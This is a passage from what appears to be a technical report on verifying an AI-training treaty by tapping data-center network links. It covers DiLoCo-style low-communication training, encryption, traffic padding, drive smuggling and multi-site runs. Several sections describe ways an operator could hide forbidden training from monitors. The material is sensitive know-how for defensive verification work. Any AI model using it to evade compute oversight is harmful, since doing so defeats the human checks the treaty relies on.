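The average bandwidth that a group needs is

B = V / (H × T × C),

where V is the number of bytes in an uncompressed exchange, H is the number of steps between exchanges, T is the step time in seconds and C is the compression factor.

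For DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters at two bytes each, V is 1.34 terabytes in each direction. With the 10-second step assumed earlier and Streaming DiLoCo's settings (H = 100 and C = 4), B is 1.34 × 10¹² / (100 × 10 × 4), or about 336 megabytes per second. That is 400 times less than the 134 gigabytes per second of ordinary training, but almost 100 times the 3.5 megabytes of text per second that a 176-GPU pod would exchange when serving users.

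### What a monitor can still measure

These methods send less data on average, so an alert set for ordinary training may never go off. Traffic totals over days are more useful. At 336 megabytes per second, a training pod would send 29 terabytes a day and receive as much, whereas a pod serving users would exchange about 0.3 terabytes of text a day, plus 1.34 terabytes once to load the model.

The verifier should count traffic in each direction separately. If every output token left the pod in its own 200-byte wrapper, a very fast chat service could send about 350 megabytes per second, as much as the training run. But it would receive far less, because users' prompts are small. A group in a run like Covenant-72B has the opposite imbalance, receiving up to 19 times as much as it sends. Large transfers of KV caches between pods could still resemble training in volume, so a high total justifies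 investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

Longer gaps between exchanges make it more likely that a tap that samples will miss them. In the example above, an exchange happens about every 17 minutes. Kryś and colleagues give an interval of 38 minutes for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. The earlier design, which samples one of 256 links at a time, had a 95% chance of catching ordinary training within two minutes. If exchanges of the same length were 100 times rarer, reaching the same chance would take more than three hours, or about 35 days if only one link carried the traffic.

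Byte counters that run continuously on every link avoid this problem, and such counters made DiLoCo easy to detect in the two-server test. The verifier can also search the record for repeated exchanges of model-sized data. In the example, each group would send about 336 gigabytes about 86 times a day, always in nearly the same amount. Weight deliveries in reinforcement learning also repeat, but they go mostly in one direction. The autocorrelation has to cover hours or days of traffic to find a period of 17 or 38 minutes.

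Spreading transfers evenly over time removes the bursts. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the model into 24 fragments, most of them similar in size, and sends one at every step, so a link carries a low and almost constant flow. The verifier can check whether this flow continues at night, when user demand falls. The flow may also keep a weak rhythm, because in the models that *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes, the fragment with the embedding layer is much larger than the others, so a larger transfer recurs every 24 steps.

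Correlated timing across pods may be a stronger sign. The synchronizer sends each new fragment to all the groups at about the same time, so their incoming traffic should rise together, while traffic to separate chat services should not match as closely. To detect this correlation, the verifier must also count traffic between the pods and ordinary servers, because the groups in this design normally exchange data only with the synchronizer. These signals are inferred from how the methods work, and a verifier would need to test them on real clusters before relying on them.

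### Memory and quality limits

Every group must hold a full copy of the model, along with its gradients and optimizer state. For DeepSeek-V3, these take up the 9.4 terabytes calculated earlier, which would fill at least 33 Rubin GPUs. DiLoCo also stores the shared weights and the outer momentum. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* puts this extra memory at two thirds of what the weights and inner optimizer need, though most of it can be kept in the servers' ordinary memory. A verifier with a register of chips can therefore work out which pods are large enough to train a model of a given size.

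Smaller groups can share one copy of the model, but then they must exchange activations at every step. If one pipeline boundary in each copy of DeepSeek-V3 crossed between groups, the forward pass alone would send 43 gigabytes per second in total (3.1 million tokens per second at about 14,000 bytes each). Compression would reduce this, with some loss of quality. Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether pipeline and tensor parallelism can achieve savings like DiLoCo's.

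Quality also tends to fall as the number of groups grows. Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same amount of text. With eight groups, the loss was 3.9% higher for a model with 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two groups, it was 0.7% higher for the smaller model and 0.1% lower for the larger one. The penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, going from two groups to eight made little difference, but 16 groups did slightly worse.

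A developer who wants a good model therefore has reason to use a few large groups, which are also easier for a verifier to find and tap than hundreds of small ones.

### Can these methods match frontier training?

Decoupled DiLoCo roughly matched ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's researchers argue that it compares better as models grow. Douillard calls it practical for "production-level" pre-training. The 12-billion-parameter run only partly supports that claim, because it tested speed but not quality.

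Covenant-72B is the largest published run based on DiLoCo, according to Rahman. Compared with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster, it scored higher on two of seven benchmarks and lower on five. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B on about half as much text as Meta used, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and differences in the data could explain some of the results.

Kryś and colleagues are more cautious and think it is unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead because they can adopt the same improvements and have far more chips. The scale demonstrated so far supports their caution. Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Rahman's forecasts for larger runs rely on experiments with at most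 16 billion parameters and 16 groups.

Low-communication training matters for a treaty even if it performs worse than frontier methods, because a state that wants a forbidden model badly enough may accept wasting half its computing. The published quality losses are small and shrink with model size, so the verifier should assume that these methods can work above the demonstrated scale until larger tests show otherwise.

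### Proposed countermeasures

Rahman concludes that these methods weaken rules that apply only to computing clusters above a certain size. The proposed remedies, including the chip tracking described earlier, mostly concern the chips and the people who run them. Future chips could also prove their approximate location by responding quickly to signals from known servers, because the speed of light limits how far away a chip can be and still respond in time. Existing chips without suitable firmware could not do this.

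Another proposal is to define clusters by memory as well as computing speed, since memory limits the size of the model a group can train. Rahman suggests requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100 GPUs. This would make violations more expensive but would not prevent them.

Rewards for whistleblowers become more effective as an operation spreads to more sites, because it needs more staff. Inspectors could also visit suspected sites at short notice. They should visit several at once, since a run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing one group.

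Rahman rates monitoring public internet traffic as very weak against distributed training when the sites are hidden among millions of ordinary connections. In a declared data center, the verifier knows where the chips are and can measure every link. But if a run spans several declared sites, the records from one site may not be enough. Ansari notes that workload classification becomes less accurate when training is spread across cloud providers. Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult unless the providers share information about traffic volumes and addresses.

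## What encrypted traffic still shows

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can read. Without the key, a verifier can usually still measure byte counts and timing, but cannot read prompts, weights or gradients. Data centers encrypt traffic at several layers, and the layer determines what information a tap can still read.

### Encryption from the front end to the GPU

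TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, protects prompts and answers as they travel between users and the service. Whether a tap at the building's edge can read them depends on where TLS ends. Cankaya writes that companies typically decrypt this traffic at relay sites closer to the user, so it often enters the data center as plaintext. But the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues assumes it arrives encrypted, because modern systems also encrypt traffic between a company's own sites. Practice probably varies, so the verifier would have to check each facility.

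MACsec encrypts traffic on a single cable between two neighboring devices. Each switch decrypts what it receives, so the data is readable inside every switch on the route. IPsec covers longer routes, often between clusters or data centers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, which promotes security products from the chip designer Rambus.

Inside a training cluster, network cards mostly use remote memory access, writing directly into another machine's memory. Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for this traffic, has its own encryption, but the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) allows cards to comply without it. Switches have to route encrypted packets without a key, so the network addresses stay readable.

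*Ultra Ethernet’s Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that operators can choose how much of each packet to encrypt. Rambus adds that operators can leave parts of the transport headers readable for inspection and debugging. A treaty could require them to do this. If the readable part included the message header, a tap could record the job number and length of each message while the data stayed encrypted.

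The innermost layer is NVLink, which NVIDIA's confidential computing features can encrypt. These features are meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner.

| Method | Where operators use it | What a tap can still read, besides packet sizes and times |
|---|---|---|
| TLS | Between users and the service, and between some internal services | Network addresses and port numbers |
| MACsec | On one cable | Ethernet addresses, which on a routed network identify only the two neighboring devices |
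| IPsec | Between clusters or sites | Addresses of the two endpoints, or only of the gateways if the operator uses a tunnel |
| Ultra Ethernet encryption | Between servers in a cluster | Network addresses, load-balancing information, a packet counter and any headers left unencrypted |
| NVLink encryption | Between GPUs | Unclear, and a tap would need the manufacturer's help |

MACsec and IPsec tunnels weaken the communication graph most, because they can hide which machines are exchanging data. The verifier can recover part of the graph by tapping closer to the servers, where each cable belongs to a known machine.

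### Are most AI networks unencrypted?

In April 2026, Cankaya wrote that most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks and that encryption is a trend specific to NVIDIA. According to Cankaya, Google's TPUs, AWS's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct, and the chips of Cerebras and Groq all lack encrypted interconnects.

NVIDIA's own document *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that NVLink traffic stays unencrypted when several of the older Hopper GPUs work together in confidential mode. NVIDIA removed the encryption from this mode to improve performance.

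Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted NVLink among up to eight GPUs in the next generation, Blackwell. Release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) list the B200 only in single-GPU mode. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts all its NVLink traffic. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. It also mentions NVIDIA software that encrypts traffic end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second.

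Operators have to switch the feature on, so adoption does not mean that every GPU uses it, and none of these sources gives the share of operators that have switched it on. Cankaya's claim is therefore plausible for the chips already installed, but it will become less reliable as Rubin racks replace older ones.

The claim about other vendors concerns the links between chips, and the network that joins servers may be different. AWS and NVIDIA announced in March 2024 that AWS's network adapter, EFA, would encrypt data between servers during distributed training. The announcement was about NVIDIA GPUs, but AWS also uses EFA to connect servers with its own Trainium chips. Google may likewise encrypt traffic between TPU pods even if the links inside each pod are unencrypted. A tap on the scale-out network may therefore capture ciphertext even where Cankaya's description of the chips is correct.

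### Why volume and timing survive

NVIDIA and Ultra Ethernet both encrypt with AES-GCM, whose ciphertext is exactly as long as the original data. Ultra Ethernet also adds a 12-byte security header and a 16-byte code for detecting changes, which together increase the size of a 4,096-byte packet by less than 0.7%. An encrypted 1.34-terabyte set of gradients is still about 1.34 terabytes, travels in the same direction and leaves when the chips have computed it.

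Encryption does prevent an observer from matching copies of the same data by their content. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the cipher combines the key with a value that changes for every message, so the same data looks different each time. If a trainer sent identical weights to 80 pods, an observer tapping plaintext links could match the copies by their hashes. On encrypted links, the observer could match them only by size and timing.

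Each encrypted Ultra Ethernet packet carries a 48-bit counter that goes up by one for every packet the network card sends. The counter is unencrypted because the receiver needs it to decrypt the packet, so a tap can read it too. If a tap sampled two packets from the same card and the counter had risen by 100 million, the card would have sent up to about 410 gigabytes in between, even if the tap had recorded none of it. This could help a verifier that samples one link at a time and would otherwise miss the rare exchanges of low-communication training. The idea is untested, and because the prover's card generates the counter, the verifier would occasionally have to compare it with its own byte counts.

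### The cost of padding

An operator can hide its traffic pattern by sending dummy data whenever it has no real data to send, which keeps the link at a constant rate. Suppose a pod of 176 GPUs serves users and has one 400-gigabit link per GPU to the rest of the cluster. Together the links can carry 8.8 terabytes per second in each direction, but prompts and answers use only about 3.5 megabytes per second.

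If the pod were training DeepSeek-R1 in a large ring, it would send an average of 268 gigabytes per second. To match that rate on the inference links, the operator would have to send about 77,000 times as much dummy data as text, or 23 petabytes a day. This would still use only 3% of the links' capacity.

But a constant rate at the average level would not match ordinary training, because gradients normally move in short bursts at full speed. To match the bursts, the operator would have to keep every link full all the time. That would interfere with the served model, since expert traffic in DeepSeek's service already needs about 21 of the 50 gigabytes per second that each GPU can send.

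Padding the outside connection is much more expensive. At 268 gigabytes per second for each of 113 pods, the example data center would need about 600 outside links of 400 gigabits per second, whereas serving users takes about 60 gigabits per second in total.

Padding a link with dummy data can only add traffic, so it cannot make a heavily used link look lightly used. A pod padded to training levels would set off the same volume alert as one that is training. The treaty could therefore count dummy data like any other traffic and require the prover to explain it. An honest operator that wants to hide from outsiders how many customers it has could still pad its links to a fixed level below the alert threshold.

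### What researchers have learned from encrypted traffic

Studies of chat services show that packet sizes and timing can reveal some of the content of encrypted conversations. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss et al., 2024) inferred the length of each token from encrypted traffic and, from these lengths alone, accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested 28 language models and trained classifiers to recognize encrypted conversations about a chosen topic. The classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

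In *NVBleed*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used delays and activity counters on NVLink, a GPU interconnect, to work out which of 18 scientific and deep learning programs was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%. They did not need to read the data, so encrypting it would not by itself have stopped them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's full confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what the chip is doing.

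These accuracy figures don't carry over to a treaty, even though a verifier has the simpler task of determining only whether a large group of chips is training. The chat studies looked at single conversations, the NVLink study used a few GPUs, and no one has published a test of a traffic classifier on a large encrypted training cluster.

It is unclear whether encryption changes the timing of the traffic. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. Its measurements on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs show inference throughput falling by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. If training throughput fell by 7.5%, a 10-second step would take about 10.8 seconds, and autocorrelation would still detect the repeating pattern. However, NVIDIA did not measure training or traffic between servers.

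It is also unclear how well a verifier could reconstruct the communication graph when tunnels hide the addresses. A cloud company could investigate both questions by running the same jobs with encryption on and off and comparing the traffic records.

### Three ways to reach the content

If the treaty requires the verifier to check what the chips computed, metadata is not enough. The prover can disclose the keys later, the two sides can agree on a point where the traffic is decrypted, or the prover can leave the tapped links unencrypted.

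Cankaya and colleagues propose that the tap hash the ciphertext while the prover stores the session keys with its own records. Once a session has ended and its keys are no longer in use, the prover could give them to a secure verification cluster, which would decrypt the recorded traffic without revealing the plaintext to the verifier. A prover that chose its own keys could hide information in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that both sides generate the keys together at random.

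Ultra Ethernet seems well suited to this method. A management system gives all members of a security domain the same key, and the network cards can derive other keys from it by a fixed formula. The standard limits each key to between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets. At 4,096 bytes per packet, a 32-byte key covers between 550 gigabytes and 100 terabytes of traffic, so storing the keys would take almost no space. The formula cannot be reversed, so the prover could hand over one sender's derived key without exposing the rest of the domain.

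Decrypting traffic at an agreed point avoids the need to store keys. In the gateway design, the tap sits behind the equipment that decrypts TLS traffic, so it can read the data directly. MACsec offers more such points, because every switch decrypts the data. However, the prover's equipment does the decrypting, so the verifier must confirm that it passes everything on unchanged and that no route bypasses the tap.

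Sending plaintext over the tapped links is technically the simplest option. Cankaya argues that customers could still keep their privacy, since most privacy-focused AI services already rely on measures such as keeping no logs and erasing data immediately. But customers would lose protection against a malicious data center operator. Cankaya responds that taps on the outside links would record any stolen data as it left. However, a record may reveal the theft only after the data is gone, whereas encryption could have prevented it. Plaintext links would also make the taps a more attractive target for spies.

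### Keys that the operator cannot read

Later disclosure works only if the prover has the keys, so it fails when they exist only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer that its owner cannot look into. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how NVIDIA's GPUs do this. When a protected virtual machine starts, its driver and the GPU agree on a secret key without sending it over the connection. The keys stay in hardware that the server's management software cannot access, and the system destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. According to Cankaya, neither the prover nor the manufacturer can recover them afterwards.

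One stated goal of this design is to stop devices attached to a computer's internal connections from leaking data. A verifier's tap on those connections would be such a device, and the chip cannot distinguish it from a spy's tap.

Confidential computing can also divide the prover's role between two companies. In NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, the AI company controls the servers it rents, and NVIDIA says that the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates the product's launch to October 21, 2026. The infrastructure provider could then truthfully tell inspectors that it cannot read the traffic. A treaty would have to bind the AI company too, since its software handles the plaintext. The AI company would also need the keys to prove that its copy of the data matches the recorded ciphertext.

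Cankaya mentions an active tap that would decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but expects it to be complex and to slow the network somewhat. The protected environment could also run software that reports to the verifier or releases keys to the verification cluster. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and avoiding that dependence was one of the main reasons to use taps. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and a state may have good reason to distrust a chip designed in a rival's territory.

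### The conflict with high-security standards

A treaty can require taps on the same cables where a security standard requires encryption. In 2024, RAND researchers proposed five security levels for protecting model weights. The highest, Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable states. Cankaya's account of the verification workshop reports that participants found a potential conflict between this level's encryption requirements for network traffic and the use of taps. They discussed workarounds, which the account does not describe.

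The conflict is smallest for a treaty that bans only large training runs. The verifier can count bytes on encrypted links, so the prover doesn't have to weaken its security. A treaty that requires checks on content has to settle who holds the keys, preferably before operators buy the hardware.

One possible compromise is to use different keys for different links. The prover could encrypt traffic between servers, where taps are practical, with keys that its own management system stores for later disclosure. It could encrypt NVLink traffic with keys held inside the chips, since the verifier has no practical way to tap those copper cables yet. The stored keys would need as much protection as the weights, because anyone with both the keys and a recording of the traffic could read all of it.

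## Monitoring the links that leave the facility

The links between a data center and the outside world are the cheapest to tap. A forbidden training run may use them because its training data has to arrive, its finished weights have to leave, and a run that spans several sites has to exchange gradients between them. To notice any of this traffic, the verifier first needs to know what the links normally carry.

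### Normal traffic

Cankaya's estimate of 600 gigabits per second for a 200,000-GPU facility starts from a single 256-GPU unit. If 6 of its 32 servers handle prefill and 26 handle decode at the speeds DeepSeek reported, the unit generates about 385,000 output tokens per second. Cankaya allows 250 bytes for each token and its wrapper, so the unit sends

385,000 × 250 ≈ 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second.

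The facility has about 780 of these units, which gives the total. Cankaya and colleagues get a similar result from slightly different assumptions. They estimate that 100,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second at 200 bytes per token, would send 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second. Twice as many GPUs would send 640 gigabits per second.

The unit receives about a fiftieth as much data as it sends. Its six prefill servers read about 442,000 tokens per second, but each prompt arrives as one block of text with roughly four bytes per token and little overhead, so the incoming traffic is 1.8 megabytes per second. At these rates, the example data center with 20,000 chips would send 7.5 gigabytes per second and receive about 0.14.

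These figures depend on the type of service and on how much text each wrapper holds. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model's bare text, and about five times as much as the text with its wrappers. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each wrapper so that the verifier can't guess the text from its hash. That would cut the large facility's outgoing traffic from 600 gigabits per second to about 70, without reducing the number of users it serves.

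Cankaya calls the 600-gigabit figure "minimum traffic for maximum inference use". In practice, chips are often idle, which lowers the traffic, while software downloads, logs and backups raise it. The verifier would therefore have to measure each facility for a few weeks, preferably with inspectors on site to confirm what the chips are doing.

### Bringing in a dataset

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) reports that Meta trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model on more than 30 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the text takes up 120 terabytes, and compression could reduce it by half or more. The example data center would normally take ten days to receive 120 terabytes, but a single 400-gigabit link could deliver it in 40 minutes. Such a download would be easy to notice because incoming traffic would jump to more than 300 times its usual level.

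Datasets with images and video vary too much to have a typical size. In one hypothetical dataset, a billion images of 500 kilobytes each take up half a petabyte, and ten million hours of video at one gigabyte per hour take up ten petabytes. Transferring all 10.5 petabytes would keep a 400-gigabit link full for two and a half days. The example data center would normally take more than two years to receive that much data.

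Counting incoming bytes works well for detecting a large video dataset but less well for text, because a prover could bring in a text corpus slowly enough to stay below any reasonable daily alert threshold. Some of the data may also be on site before the taps are installed, and synthetic data generated in the building never crosses the outside links. Taps on the storage network are more useful in these cases because they record servers reading the data during training, however it entered the building.

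An operator might also have an innocent reason for a large download, such as loading a new model or copying a customer's documents so that a chatbot can search them. The verifier could ask the prover to declare any incoming transfer above a few terabytes, and could then check a sample of the declarations.

### Data carried in on drives

A dataset can be carried into the facility on hard drives instead of arriving over a network. Cankaya and colleagues put the price of a 28-terabyte drive at about €500. Five would hold the text corpus, and 375 would hold the larger dataset.

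At least one company has reportedly carried training data to a data center on hard drives. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced NVIDIA chips at a Malaysian data center and planned to train a model there. The engineers later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters. A tap on the data center's outside links would have missed both the dataset and the model.

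According to Huang and Lin, the company chose drives because an internet transfer could have taken months. That suggests a slow connection. Sending 80 terabytes takes 74 days at 100 megabits per second, but less than half an hour at 400 gigabits per second. An operator with private fiber has much less reason to move data on drives, unless it wants to avoid a tap.

The story relies on unnamed people involved in the trips. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story published a week later, says Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking whether anyone had broken the law. The ministry added that Malaysia doesn't classify servers with these chips as controlled goods.

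The verifier can treat the building's doors as another link to monitor. Inspectors could record every storage device that enters or leaves, and the treaty could require staff to connect new drives only to one declared machine behind a storage tap. The tap would hash the data as it would any other transfer. This should be easier than searching luggage at a border, because a data center has few doors and its operator can usually plan deliveries.

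### Sending out a checkpoint

DeepSeek-R1's weights take up 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The table compares this with the normal outgoing traffic of three facilities.

| GPUs | Normal outgoing traffic | Time to send 1.34 TB at that rate | Share of a day's outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.77 Gb/s | 3.9 hours | 16% |
| 20,000 | 60 Gb/s | 3 minutes | 0.2% |
| 200,000 | 600 Gb/s | 18 seconds | 0.02% |

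A copy of the weights would noticeably increase the small unit's traffic for the day, but at the largest facility it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user demand. Even if the whole transfer took place within one hour, it would raise the largest facility's traffic for that hour by only 0.5%. A checkpoint that another site could use to resume training would be several times larger because it also includes the optimizer's state, but it would still be small compared with that facility's traffic.

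The direction of traffic doesn't help much either, because a data center that serves users already sends out far more than it receives. The destination is more informative. An 8,000-token answer is about 2 megabytes with its wrappers, so a checkpoint is as large as 670,000 such answers. If the data center communicated with its users directly, a verifier could easily find a checkpoint transfer by adding up the bytes sent to each address.

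A model's answers often pass through the company's relay sites. A tap at the building would then record heavy traffic to a few addresses that the company owns, and the verifier would have to separate the individual connections or tap the relay sites as well.

Some companies have their own reasons to watch outgoing traffic, such as preventing the theft of model weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a 2024 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to do this by limiting or monitoring outgoing bandwidth. They note that Anthropic includes such limits in its ASL-3 security measures, a set of protections for its more capable models. Weights are very large compared with the text a model produces, so a thief would need a long time to transfer them under a tight limit.

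The table suggests that a single limit at the edge of a large building would give little protection. A limit close to the chips can be much tighter, especially if the wrappers are added further out. A 256-GPU unit generates 385,000 tokens each second, which take up only 0.77 megabytes at two bytes per token. At that rate, sending the weights out of the unit would take 20 days. But small amounts from many units add up, so the verifier would also need to track the total for the building.

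The same limits could serve both security and a treaty, but the threats are different. A company worried about theft can set the limit itself and make exceptions when it wants to move a model. Under a treaty, the company is the party that might break the rules, so the verifier has to control the exceptions. The verifier could, for example, require advance notice of every transfer of weights, with a hash to check against a list of approved models.

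### Training across several sites

Companies already train models across several sites. Lockwood writes that Google trained its first Gemini models on groups of 4,096 TPUs in several data centers. Each group held one copy of the model, and the groups trained synchronously. According to Kryś and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were also trained across several sites, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. Epoch AI says Google split Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

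The main motive is electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers. Companies are building the connections to match:

- In November 2025, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) announced a private fiber network between its AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts about 700 miles apart. Microsoft had laid more than 120,000 miles of new fiber in a year.
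- Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth over $10 billion.
- Smaller customers can now rent a multi-site cluster too. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart over 12 strands of fiber. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), from a supplier to the project, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second, enough to send DeepSeek-R1's gradients in well under a second.

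To study how far training across multiple sites could scale, Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run with 3.7 million GPUs, split among 23 sites in the eastern United States that are connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as DeepSeek-R1, and the sites would combine their gradients at every step.

The step time depends on the amount of text, which is 2,000 trillion tokens for this run. Epoch AI estimates that steps of more than about 1.1 billion tokens would bring sharply diminishing returns. At 1.1 billion tokens per step, the run needs 1.8 million steps, and each must take just under five seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. At two bytes per parameter, neighboring sites have to exchange about 1.15 petabits in each direction per step. A connection of 6 petabits per second would need 0.19 seconds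 for this, and the signal's travel time through the fiber would add 0.024 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer.

Such a connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for installing fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers, excluding chips. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because a network of sites is more complicated to build and has more points of failure.

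A treaty can't rely on the cost of fiber to keep a training run inside one building. But a run split across sites like this would be very easy to detect, because every site would send each neighbor about 230 terabits per second, averaged over each step. Cankaya estimates that a site with 160,000 GPUs would send its users only about 0.5 terabits per second.

The same comparison works at the example's scale. If the prover trained DeepSeek-R1 jointly with a second site, using 10-second steps, the two would exchange an average of 134 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is 18 times the data center's normal outgoing traffic and almost 1,000 times its normal incoming traffic.

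Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo would cut the average to about 336 megabytes per second. Traffic at that rate would add less than 5% to the outgoing total, which a verifier could easily miss, but would more than triple the incoming total. Incoming bytes are therefore the better signal of training across sites, at least for a data center that mostly serves text. In a facility ten times as large, incoming traffic would rise by only about 24%, and users who upload a lot of video could hide the increase completely. The compressed weight updates used in reinforcement learning can be smaller still, and might add only a few percent.

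### Matching records from both ends

Suppose the prover declares two data centers joined by private fiber, and the verifier has a tap at each end. Every byte that leaves the first site should arrive at the second. Light takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer in fiber, so the trip from Wisconsin to Atlanta would take roughly 6 milliseconds, or somewhat more if the cable takes a detour. The clocks at the two ends can be far less accurate than the German stock exchange's taps, which have nanosecond accuracy.

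If the first site sends more than the second receives, some of the data may have gone to an undeclared third site. If it sends less, another source may be feeding the link. This comparison can reveal small discrepancies even when the link is busy. If the sites exchange a petabyte a day and the counters agree to within 0.01%, the unexplained amount is at most 100 gigabytes a day, less than a tenth of a DeepSeek-R1 checkpoint. Both taps have to count traffic in the same way, because equipment along the route may add or remove packet headers.

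Hashes make the match stronger. If both taps divide the data at the same points, identical content gives identical hashes, even when the verifier can't read it. This also works for encrypted data, as long as nobody decrypts and re-encrypts it between the taps.

A verifier can also use records from two sites to interpret events that would be ambiguous from one site's records alone. A 1.34-terabyte transfer out of the first site could be a backup. But if the second site receives it, loads it onto its chips and begins a training run, the verifier has good reason to count both sites' computing toward the same model. Regular bursts of traffic at one site could have many causes, but a group of sites that all exchange the same amount of data every 17 minutes is probably training together.

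All this depends on having a tap at the other end of the link, which the verifier won't have at a site outside the treaty. The verifier could require every high-capacity private link to end at another monitored facility. Traffic to the public internet has no monitored facility at the other end, so the verifier would have to limit it or check its content.

A perfect match confirms where the data went, but the verifier still has to find out what the data was to determine whether the traffic is legal.

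### Private fiber, caches and backups

A fast private link is only weak evidence of forbidden training. Microsoft says its network will support pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and that it can move work between sites to keep the chips busy. The same link might carry gradients one week and customers' files the next. An alert based on capacity alone would flag every large company that connects its data centers.

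Private fiber also complicates the inventory. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that some of the network's cables are new and others were bought years ago and repurposed, so recent construction permits would not reveal every route. A single cable can contain hundreds of strands, and Epoch AI assumes 288 in its calculations. Inspectors would have to check that untapped strands are unused, then seal them or recheck them later.

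Sending KV caches between data centers can produce as much steady traffic as a low-communication training run. In the earlier example, a service split between two data centers sends 1.6 gigabytes of KV cache per second, almost five times the traffic of the DiLoCo example. The direction of traffic helps distinguish the two, because only DiLoCo sends similar amounts both ways. Operators also keep copies of their models at several sites, so releasing a new model can send terabytes to all of them within the same hour. Such releases are rare enough for the prover to announce each one.

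Backups are harder to distinguish from checkpoints because both are large transfers out of the building to a single destination. Many operators run backups every night. If a data center backed up ten storage systems a night, each in a single transfer of more than one terabyte, a verifier that investigated every transfer above that size would have 3,650 false alarms a year from backups alone.

The treaty's own record-keeping could be the largest source of backup traffic. Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover has to keep everything it sends out, which they put at up to 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs. For the 20,000 chips in the example, that is about 690 terabytes a day. Keeping a second copy in another building would double the data center's outgoing traffic and send the equivalent of more than 500 checkpoints a day. The verifier therefore has a practical reason to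 insist on more efficient storage, which Cankaya and colleagues say could shrink the archive by several orders of magnitude.

The simplest way to reduce these alarms is to let the prover declare the addresses of its backup sites and its usual backup schedule, and to investigate only transfers that don't fit. The prover could hide a model in the declared backups if nobody ever examined them, so the verifier could hash all of them and ask the prover to produce the contents of a few at random. A secure facility trusted by both sides could examine those contents and easily distinguish customer records from model weights, even if the backups were the same size.

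## Checking recorded traffic against declared work

Byte counts can show that a data center sent a terabyte to a backup site, but not whether the data was customer records or a forbidden model. To find out without reading the prover's data, the verifier can collect hashes of the traffic and later challenge the prover to produce the data behind a few of them. The prover can't substitute other data, because it wouldn't match the hashes.

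### From the cable to the verdict

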